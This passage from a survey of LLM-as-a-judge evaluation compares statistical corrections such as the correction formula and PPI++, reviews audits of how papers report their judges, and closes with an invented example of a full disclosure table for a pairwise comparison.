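Li derives the same result for researchers who correct the score of an agent's new version with error rates measured on the old one. If the versions differ greatly in quality and the judge has similar error rates on both, the correction helps because it restores a gap that the judge had shrunk. If the versions are close in quality, most of the judged gap may come from a difference in the judge's error rates, and the correction enlarges that gap.

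Fiedler tested the methods on the MMLU-Pro comparison of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, using a third of the questions in each subject as the labelled sample. The version with shared labels used only Qwen's labels, as a company might when testing a new model against one whose answers it has already labelled. The table shows Gemma's lead in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets, when Mistral Large is the judge. The last row shows PPI++, a different correction method that the next part explains.

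| | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | 0.3 | 4.8 |
| Judged lead | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Formula, shared labels | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Formula, labels for each model | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) |
| PPI++, labels for each model | −0.7 (−5.0 to 3.4) | 14.2 (9.0 to 19.5) |

In both subjects, correcting with shared labels was worse than not correcting. Separate labels for each model removed the false certainty, but the formula's interval in biology was too wide to be useful. PPI++ put the right model ahead in biology but greatly overstated its lead. Fiedler concludes that researchers should doubt every method when the judge is this weak.

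Fiedler proposes two diagnostics, J for each system and the difference in J between systems. A low J makes corrected rates unstable, and a difference far from zero means that the systems should not share labels. In biology, J was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, a clear warning. In mathematics, the values were 0.40 and 0.52, and the interval for their difference included zero, yet shared labels still produced a false lead for Qwen. Fiedler therefore treats an interval that includes zero as necessary but not sufficient for sharing labels.

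J can be the same for both systems even when the judge favours one of them. In the earlier example of two equally good systems, sensitivity and specificity each differed by 14 points, but J was 0.60 for both. Correcting the scores with shared labels would increase the false lead from 14 points to 23. Researchers who want to share labels should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately.

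These checks require labelled answers from every system, which is some of the labelling that sharing was meant to avoid. Sharing makes more sense once researchers have shown that a judge's error rates are stable across a group of systems and want to run further tests on the same group.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the judged rate without estimating sensitivity and specificity. It adds the average difference between the human labels and the judge's verdicts in the labelled sample:

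PPI estimate = judged rate in the test set + (human rate − judged rate in the labelled sample)

If people accept 64.6% of B's labelled answers and the judge accepts 72% of them, PPI subtracts 7.4 points from B's judged rate in the test set.

PPI++ adds a weight, λ, that depends on how informative the judge is:

PPI++ estimate = human rate in the labelled sample + λ × (judged rate in the test set − judged rate in the labelled sample)

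With a λ of 1, the estimate is ordinary PPI, and with a λ of 0, it is the human rate alone. Researchers choose the λ that minimises the estimate's variance. When the judge is barely better than chance, λ is close to 0, so a bad judge has little effect on the estimate.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that with large random samples PPI is always more precise than the correction formula, unless the judge is perfect, and that PPI++ is at least as precise as PPI. However, the formula can cope with a labelled sample that contains a different share of correct answers than the test set. The table shows both properties for System A, whose true rate is 71.4%. The last column assumes that only half of the labelled answers are correct, while the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same:

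| Method | Margin of error with 200 random labels | Expected estimate if half of the labelled answers are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±6.3 points | 50% |
| Correction formula | ±7.7 points | 71.4% |
| PPI | ±5.7 points | 65% |
| PPI++ | ±4.9 points | 59% |

PPI assumes that the average difference between human and judge scores is the same in the labelled sample and the test set. That difference changes with the share of correct answers, because the judge's errors are mostly too high on incorrect answers and too low on correct ones. PPI++ does worse in the last column because it relies more on the human rate in the labelled sample. The formula assumes only that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both sets.

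The best method therefore depends on where the labels come from. If people label a random sample of each system's own answers, PPI++ is better. If the labels come from an older collection with an unusual share of correct answers, the correction formula is safer, provided the judge's error rates are the same on the new answers. PPI++ needs the same condition when it uses another system's labels. Fiedler shows that it is then unbiased only if λ is 1 ÷ J, which turns it into the correction formula.

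Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes for Claude Opus 4 against three other models. They used a random 10% of the votes as labels, 41 to 49 per comparison, and GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. The 90% intervals for Claude's win rate were 76 to 96 points wide with the formula, 35 to 44 with PPI and 27 to 30 with PPI++. But 45 human labels alone would give an interval about 25 points wide for a win rate near 50%, by the standard calculation for a proportion. The judges, whose J was between 0.14 and 0.46, therefore seem to have added little or no information to the labels.

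Both approaches work with rating scales. PPI can use numerical scores directly, while the formula needs the probability of each judge score given each human score, which is 30 separate error rates for six grades. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* simulated 1,000 conference papers and a judge that avoided extreme grades. People would have given 250 papers a "weak accept". The judge gave that grade to 312, and the correction, using 200 labelled papers, reduced the count to 265. The corrected count varied about five times as much between simulations as the judge's count.

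### Constrained maximum likelihood

Maximum likelihood is another way to combine the labels with the judge's verdicts. It finds the true rate, sensitivity and specificity that make the observed verdicts and labels most probable. In large samples, its estimate of the true rate is as precise as that of PPI++. With few labels, however, the estimated sensitivity and specificity can be implausible and distort the estimate of the true rate.

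To estimate how often a model fails, *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) restricts the judge's error rates to a plausible range, which it takes from a human-labelled sample. If the judge recognises 16 of the 20 failures in that sample, the method considers only detection rates between about 67% and 87%. The range narrows with more labels.

Like PPI++, this method assumes that the labelled answers are representative of the test set. It also assumes that the judge's true error rates lie in or near the chosen ranges. If they don't, the estimate is biased. Shen and colleagues accept a small bias in exchange for less random variation, which makes sense when labels are scarce. But if the ranges are wrong and stay fixed, collecting more data doesn't remove the bias, and an unconstrained method eventually does better.

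In tests on toxic comments and unsafe model responses, the constraints reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%. When the researchers grouped the responses by the judge's confidence and estimated separate error rates for each group, the reduction reached about 30%. Because this measure squares the errors, the typical error fell by about 5% and 16% in these best cases. Their mathematical analysis covers fixed values for the error rates, not the ranges they used in the tests.

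### Weak judges and unrepresentative labels

The correction formula divides by J, so it magnifies every error when the judge is weak. At a J of 0.1, a one-point error in the judged rate becomes a ten-point error in the corrected rate. In Fiedler's biology test, the formula put Gemma's accuracy at 57.5%, with an interval from 0% to 100%.

The formula can also give impossible results. If the specificity is 0.80, we expect the judge to accept 20% of the answers even from a system that gets everything wrong. A judged rate of 15% would then produce a negative corrected rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that looked for defects in the work of transaction agents and found none in a batch where people confirmed 23. The formula gives a corrected defect rate of zero or less here, whatever the judge's error rates. We therefore can't infer anything about the true rate from a judged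 defect rate of 0% unless people check some of the work.

The labels also have to measure the same thing as the verdicts. The sensitivity of about 0.2 in *Catching One in Five* is the share of defect patterns that the judge found, but the formula needs the share of defective turns in a conversation. The paper therefore presents its corrected rates only as rough illustrations.

Borrowed error rates can mislead even if the judge treats all systems alike, as *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows for agents that solve tasks in different ways. Suppose a judge recognises 95% of successes in short runs and 75% in long ones. If half of the successes in the labelled sample come from long runs, the judge's sensitivity on that sample is 85%. For an agent with 80% of its successes in long runs, the sensitivity is 79%, so correcting its score with the borrowed 85% would make the agent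 look worse than it is. Researchers can reduce this error by correcting short and long runs separately and combining the results, but each group needs enough labels.

Crayton had both problems when correcting the difference between a prompt that expressed confidence in the model's knowledge and a neutral one. Each prompt had only 48 labelled responses, and the interval for the corrected difference included zero. These responses also came from a different set than the 300 cases under study. More labels of the same kind would have narrowed the interval, but Crayton would still have had to assume that the scorer made the same errors on both sets.

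### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can at most halve the number of human labels needed. The judge's accuracy here is the share of answers on which it agrees with the true labels, and the result assumes this is at least 50%. The limit applies to every unbiased correction method that uses random samples of correct-or-incorrect labels and verdicts, however many answers the judge grades.

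The proof uses the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels. With unlimited verdicts, the labels become as informative as a larger number of labels without a judge:

largest possible multiplier = 1 ÷ (1 − correlation²)

If the judge is no more accurate than the model, the squared correlation is at most 0.5, so the multiplier is at most 2 and can be much lower. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right, and a judge accepts five of the incorrect answers and rejects five of the correct ones. The judge is also right 90% of the time, but half of its rejections are mistakes. The squared correlation is about 0.2 and the multiplier is about 1.25, so a team would need about 400 labels instead of 500.

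Dorner and colleagues calculated the multiplier for several models on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, and on MT-Bench. With verdicts of correct or incorrect, the multiplier exceeded 2 only when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts raised the multiplier slightly, to just above 2 for Llama 3 70B. These models are from 2024 or earlier, but the mathematical limit does not depend on model generation.

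A judge can save more human labels if judging is easier than answering, for example because the judge has a reliable reference answer. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit for PPI rises from 2 to 4. However, a higher limit doesn't guarantee larger savings. In the example at the start of this section, the multiplier is only 1.9, even though the judge agrees with people on 87% of System A's answers and A is right on only 71%.

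### Reporting corrected scores

Fiedler's checklist asks researchers to state:

- what the number estimates, whether they corrected it, and by which method;
- whether they are measuring one system or comparing several, since a comparison needs stronger assumptions;
- how many labels they used, and whether the systems shared them, with a justification if they did;
- the confidence interval and the sources of variation it includes;
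- the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J, with intervals;
- for a comparison, the difference in J between the systems, with an interval.

If J is low or differs between the systems, Fiedler recommends making a weaker claim instead of picking the method with the most favourable result.

Overall agreement with people can't replace sensitivity and specificity in such a report. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with 90% agreement can put a system's score up to 10 points too high or too low. In the worst case, it could therefore reverse the order of two systems almost 20 points apart.

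Raw and corrected scores should not appear in the same column, because they estimate different quantities. A raw score is the share of answers that the judge accepts, while a corrected score estimates the share that people would accept. If a paper listed System A's corrected 71.4% next to System B's raw 72%, B would rank first, although A leads by about 7 points when each system's score is corrected with its own labels. Researchers can publish the raw scores of all systems in one column and the corrected scores, with their intervals, in another. If a system has no labels of its own and there is no good reason to use another system's, its cell in the corrected column should stay empty.

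## What papers disclose about their judges

Whether two scores from LLM judges are comparable often depends on details such as the judge's version, how ties are counted and where the human labels came from. Several audits have counted how often papers report such details. The audits cover different kinds of papers, and some of their percentages are easy to misread.

### How often researchers validate their judges

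The largest audit, *Order in the Evaluation Court* (2026), began with 14,171 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at four conferences on language technology. Three open models answered four yes-or-no questions about each paper, including whether it dealt with text generation and whether it used an LLM judge. The audit used the majority answer, and a fourth model then checked the answers for the text-generation papers. The audit kept only the 3,334 papers on the 30 most common tasks, such as dialogue, translation and summarisation.

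The share of these papers that used an LLM judge rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025. Of the 679 papers that used one, 254 (37.4%) compared its results with a human evaluation, 179 had a human evaluation but did not make that comparison, and 246 had no human evaluation.

Eleven researchers checked the models' answers on 110 papers. The final answers matched the human ones for 95% of papers on whether the paper used a judge, but for only 77% on whether it was about text generation. The audit's main figure on validation, 37.4%, comes from a question the researchers added later, which asked whether a paper compared its judge with people. A single model answered that question, and the published agreement figures do not cover it.

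The figure could be too low, because the model answered this question only for papers with both a judge and a human evaluation, which may have excluded papers that tested their judge on existing human labels. Judges that were compared with humans also did not necessarily do well. Average correlations with human scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.71, depending on the criterion and the type of correlation.

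### How "under 8%" changed its meaning

The abstract of the same audit gives a much lower figure, calling validation scarce, with "<8% of papers comparing the two". Both figures count the same 254 papers, but the abstract's is a percentage of all 3,334 papers, four fifths of which had no judge to validate.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff mistakenly cite this result as fewer than 8% of the studies that use an LLM judge, which would mean that only about 50 of the 679 papers validated their judge. The mistake is easy to make because the abstract does not state what the 8% is a share of.

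| Denominator | Papers | Share that compared the judge with people |
|---|---|---|
| All text-generation papers in the audit | 3,334 | 7.6% |
| Papers with an LLM judge | 679 | 37.4% |
| Papers with both a judge and a human evaluation | 433 | 58.7% |

The middle row shows how often researchers validate their judges. The percentage in the top row would rise if more papers used judges, even if researchers validated them no more often.

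Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, found that 36 of 49 healthcare studies reported no test for judge bias and 13 involved no human experts. Only three studies (6%) tested for position bias, but most had no need to, because only seven compared answers in pairs and the order of two answers cannot affect a judge that sees one at a time. No study tested whether verdicts stayed the same over time, which is harder to excuse because it matters for every study that uses a judge repeatedly.

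### What papers report about the human labels

A paper can count as having validated its judge without explaining where the human labels came from. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, read 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people evaluated longer generated texts. They looked for 20 details and gave credit for even a brief mention. Not every detail applies to every study, so they expected most studies to report 15 or 16, but the median paper reported seven.

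Most papers gave the number of items (85%) and the number of annotators (77%). Only about half included the annotators' instructions, and 46% reported how well the annotators agreed with each other, which is needed to interpret a judge's agreement with people. Papers that used the labels to validate a judge were not clearly better at reporting these details. The percentages are approximate, because the readers who coded the papers tested their own agreement on only five of them and reached a kappa of 0.51 on the yes-or-no questions.

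### Prompts, settings and reconstruction

Pattnayak and Bhatia (2026), in *ReproEvalCard*, audited 55 papers on systems that work in several steps, for example by retrieving documents before answering, using tools or passing one prompt's output to the next. For each paper, they recorded whether eight kinds of information were present, partial or missing. The table shows how often three of them were present:

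| | Retrieval systems | Agents | Prompt chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation prompts | 48% | 31% | 44% |
| Judge model, version, settings and decision procedure | 59% | 42% | 53% |
| Random seeds, sampling strategy or number of runs | 12% | 17% | 14% |

Among papers that use an LLM judge, disclosure rates are probably higher than these. The coding scheme had no category for "not applicable", so a paper that checked answers against a key and had no judge could still count as missing a judge prompt. Some of the papers, such as ReAct, a 2022 paper on agents, also predate the widespread use of LLM judges.

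Pattnayak and Bhatia then tried to reconstruct the evaluations in 20 of the papers and succeeded with two. They used only each paper and its appendix, not the published code, and required a full description of the model, prompts, decoding settings, retrieved material and evaluation procedure. A paper would therefore fail if some of its settings appeared only in its public code, or if it described its judge fully but left out the prompt for the tested system.

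Even the two successes are doubtful, because the study's own table lists none of the 20 papers as fully specifying the base model, the decoding settings or the generation prompt. By the strict rule, all 20 should have failed. The study shows that readers often cannot repeat an evaluation from the paper alone. It did not test whether the missing details would have changed any results, so it does not show how many published scores are wrong.

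The original G-Eval paper was among those that Pattnayak and Bhatia could not reconstruct. It named GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without fixed versions and had no seed for its random sampling. Later papers that report "G-Eval scores" therefore refer to a procedure that the original paper did not fully specify.

### Similar names for different things

Researchers can use CALM to measure a judge's biases or the similarly named CaLLM to change its output. CALM, from Ye and colleagues, stands for Comprehensive Assessment of Language Model Judge Biases. It changes an answer or an instruction in a way that should not matter and checks whether the verdict changes. It covers 12 biases, including preferences for answers with fake citations and for answers that the prompt describes as popular. CaLLM, from *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge*, stands for Multi-Calibrated Large Language Models and corrects a judge's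 confidence after it has judged.

The two methods also use different standards for bias. CALM checks whether the verdict stays the same after the change, while CaLLM compares the judge's confidence with human preferences.

At least three papers on LLM judges are called *Judging the Judges*. The one by Shi, Ma and colleagues studies position bias, and Soumik's compares nine ways to reduce bias. *Judging the Judges: Evaluating Alignment and Vulnerabilities in LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) compares LLM judges with people. It recommends reporting Scott's pi, a chance-corrected measure similar to Cohen's kappa, because percent agreement barely distinguished the judges in the study. The similarly titled *Who Judges the Judge?* presents the Jury-on-Demand method, and *Who judges the judges?* (2026) is about monitoring whether deployed language models comply with rules.

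Surnames and years do not always identify a paper. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite *Order in the Evaluation Court* as "Yang et al., 2026", which would also fit the study by Yang, Hou and Yang on replacing one judge with another. Giving the full title, including any subtitle, removes the ambiguity with almost no extra effort.

### Variants under a borrowed name

Researchers often adapt a known method and keep its name. Here are three versions of G-Eval alongside the original:

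- The original used GPT-4, a scale of 1 to 5 and the average of 20 samples at temperature 1.
- *STELLAR-E* (2026), a system for generating test data, uses Gemini models and a scale of 1 to 10. It sets the temperature to 0, evaluates each criterion separately and averages the results.
- *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* keeps the 20 samples at temperature 1 but uses a scale of 0 to 4. It also gives the judge a reference answer and takes its prompt from another paper.
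- *AXIS* (2025), a study of unusual patterns in time series, uses a scale of 1 to 5 and reads the probabilities of the grades directly. If the program cannot clearly extract a grade, it records a cautious default.

A "G-Eval score" of 4 is the highest grade in the personalization paper, the second-highest whole-number grade in *AXIS*, and half the pass mark of 8 in *STELLAR-E*.

The change to temperature 0 also matters because 20 samples would then be nearly identical, and averaging them would not recover the probabilities of the other grades. *STELLAR-E*'s description of its method does not mention reading those probabilities directly. If it uses the written grades, it lacks the probability weighting that distinguished G-Eval from simply asking for a score.

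Both *STELLAR-E* and *AXIS* acknowledge that they changed the G-Eval method. Copying their scores into a table under the heading "G-Eval" could therefore confuse readers.

A paper can also use much the same scoring rule as G-Eval without using the name. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) weights scores from 0 to 100 by their probabilities. It credits a 2025 protocol and calls the weighting that protocol's key innovation, although G-Eval weighted grades by probability in 2023. Its formula also omits G-Eval's division by the total probability of the grades. If a judge assigned 90% probability to "80" and 10% to a word that is not a number, this formula would give 72, while G-Eval's would give 80.

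The same paper cites earlier studies as evidence that its judge agrees with people. Chehbouni and colleagues describe this as a common habit, in which researchers assume that a judge validated in one setting will also work in another. An earlier validation is useful evidence only if the new study uses the same judge configuration on similar answers.

Later descriptions of PoLL, the panel of small judges, leave out different details. *Who judges the judges?* mentions that PoLL has two voting functions. *Learning an Efficient Multi-Turn Dialogue Evaluator from Multiple LLM Judges* (2025) mentions only that every judge has equal weight, which is true of both a majority vote and an average. Acharya and colleagues refer to PoLL's aggregation rule as if there were only one. Neither of the last two papers mentions that the rule depends on the task.

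*Polistemics* (2026), which evaluates how models present political information, describes its judges in enough detail that readers do not need to know how PoLL works. It credits Verga and colleagues for the idea of a panel. In its own panel, three smaller models answer yes or no, and at least two have to agree, which matches PoLL's rule for correct-or-incorrect verdicts. *Polistemics* also requires the judges to come from different model families than the tested models.

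Even an exact method name does not identify the judge if the paper doesn't name the underlying model. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested 30 judges that decided whether an agent had completed a task on a phone. Their accuracy ranged from 76% to 91%, depending on the method and the underlying model, and the choice of judge changed agents' rankings by up to 13 places.

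The same study shows why a paper needs to report its voting threshold. The researchers combined six judging methods, all using GPT-5-mini. When at least three methods had to accept a run, 90.0% of the accepted runs were real successes, and the ensemble found 93.3% of all successes. When at least five had to accept, 95.1% of the accepted runs were real successes, but the ensemble found only 67.4% of all successes. For every 100 real successes, the ensemble therefore accepts about 104 runs at the lower threshold and about 71 at the higher one.

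### What the checklists cover

Two recent checklists deal with LLM judges in detail. ReproEvalCard has ten fields for the information needed to repeat an evaluation. LLJ Cards, by Chehbouni and colleagues, has 45 questions on five cards: the context, the evaluation criteria, the trial phase, the final judge and the evaluation of the judge.

| Information | ReproEvalCard | LLJ Cards |
|---|---|---|
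| Judge model and version | Yes | Yes, with size and date of access |
| Judge prompt | Yes | Yes, including any reference material |
| Decision procedure and final score | Yes | Yes, with a reason for the choice |
| Seeds and number of runs | Yes | No separate question, but asks about reliability tests |
| What the evaluation is meant to measure | Only through the prompt and metrics | Nine questions |
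| Other prompts and models tried | No | Yes |
| Validation of the judge | No | Yes |
| Retrieved documents, tools and intermediate steps | Yes | No |
| Plans for maintaining or retiring the judge | No | Yes, for continuing evaluations |

ReproEvalCard is better suited to repeating a complicated evaluation, while LLJ Cards are better for deciding whether its result is meaningful. Neither has a separate field for the order of the answers, the tie rule or the treatment of unreadable replies. A careful researcher could report these under the decision procedure or the final score, but another could write only "majority vote" and consider the field complete. As the earlier examples showed, the tie rule alone can change a win rate from 40% to 67%.

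According to Pattnayak and Bhatia, EvalCards, a format that Dhar and colleagues proposed in 2025, covers evaluations across many tasks but does not specifically cover the materials needed to rerun one. *Order in the Evaluation Court* found more than ten variations of "overall quality" among the criteria in the papers it reviewed and could not verify that they meant the same thing. It recommends that researchers name the quality each metric is supposed to measure and validate judges against human judgments.

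A paper can describe its judge's prompt completely without disclosing the other prompts that were tried. If ten prompts were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, with a standard deviation of 2 points, the most favourable one would still score about 3 points above the average. *LLM-as-evaluator in Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) warns that judging is now so cheap that researchers can try prompts until one gives the result they want, and suggests that they register their procedure before they run the judge.

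### Objections to fuller reporting

Even a precise description of a judge may be of little use once the model is gone. Providers update and retire models, and Chehbouni and colleagues acknowledge that this makes many studies difficult to replicate exactly. They ask researchers whether they offer an open-source alternative. An alternative helps, but it is a different judge, so readers also need to know how closely its verdicts match the original's.

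When a judge model has been retired, readers cannot rerun it, but they can still interpret its results if the paper describes how it was used. For example, if a paper states that the model judged each pair in both orders and that conflicting verdicts counted as ties, readers can see that the reported win rate is not comparable with one that excludes conflicts. If the researchers also published the tested systems' answers and the judge's replies, others could apply a different tie rule or have a new judge grade the same answers.

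Full disclosure does not make scores comparable if they measure different things, such as whether an answer is correct and whether users like it. But it lets readers see the mismatch and sometimes convert scores to a common basis. For example, if a paper gives its counts of wins, losses and ties, readers can recalculate its score under a different tie rule.

The objection that reporting takes too much effort is stronger for some details than for others. Mei and colleagues accept that researchers developing models quickly may put speed before documentation, but reply that most of the essential details of a human evaluation fit into one paragraph, and give an example from their own study. The judge's model name, prompt and temperature are already in the code that ran it, so publishing them takes minutes. Validating a judge with human labels takes much longer, but researchers who lacked the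 resources to do it can say so in one sentence.

A long checklist may also produce careless answers. Mei and colleagues point out that researchers usually complete such forms themselves and that reviewers rarely check them. Publishing the prompts, replies and verdicts along with the form would help, because readers can check those directly.

### An example of adequate disclosure

*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* gives much of what a reader needs to know about its judges in one paragraph. It names the model behind each judged score and states that at least three of five judgments must agree. It also reports that five experts relabelled a sample of each judge's decisions without seeing the judge's verdict or the name of the tested model.

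The following invented disclosure covers a pairwise comparison of two customer-service systems, X and Y:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Estimand | Share of similar questions on which experienced support staff would prefer X's answer, with ties as half |
| Items | 500 questions drawn at random from customer emails of May 2026; one answer per system |
| Judge | gpt-oss-120b, run on our own computers on 3 November 2026; temperature 0, medium reasoning effort; neither system uses a related model |
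| Prompt | Full text in the appendix; the judge sees the question, both answers and the relevant help page, and may declare a tie |
| Choice of prompt | We tried four prompts on 60 other questions and kept the one that agreed best with staff; the appendix has all four results |
| Calls and order | Two calls per question, one in each order |
| Extraction | The program reads the last line of the reply and repeats the call once if it finds no verdict |
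| Outcomes | X preferred twice: 228. Y preferred twice: 142. Tie twice: 46. Opposite winners: 52, of which 37 favoured the first slot. Tie in one order only: 28. Unreadable reply: 4 |
| Combination rule | A system wins if the judge prefers it in both orders; everything else counts as half a win |
| Judged win rate | 58.6% for X (95% interval 54.9% to 62.3%, which covers only the choice of questions) |
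| Human validation | Two support workers labelled 150 further questions from the same emails, without system names or judge verdicts; a third settled disagreements. The two agreed on 74% (kappa 0.56), and the judge's combined verdict matched the final label on 70% (kappa 0.52) |
| Corrected win rate | 59.3% for X (95% interval 52% to 66%), by prediction-powered inference with the 150 labels |
| Length | X's answers are 17% longer on average; we did not adjust for this |
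| Data | All answers, judge replies and human labels are public |

To compare X with a system from another paper, a reader can recalculate X's win rate using that paper's tie rule. The rate is 45.6% if the rule counts clear wins as a share of all questions, and 61.6% if it excludes questions without a clear winner.
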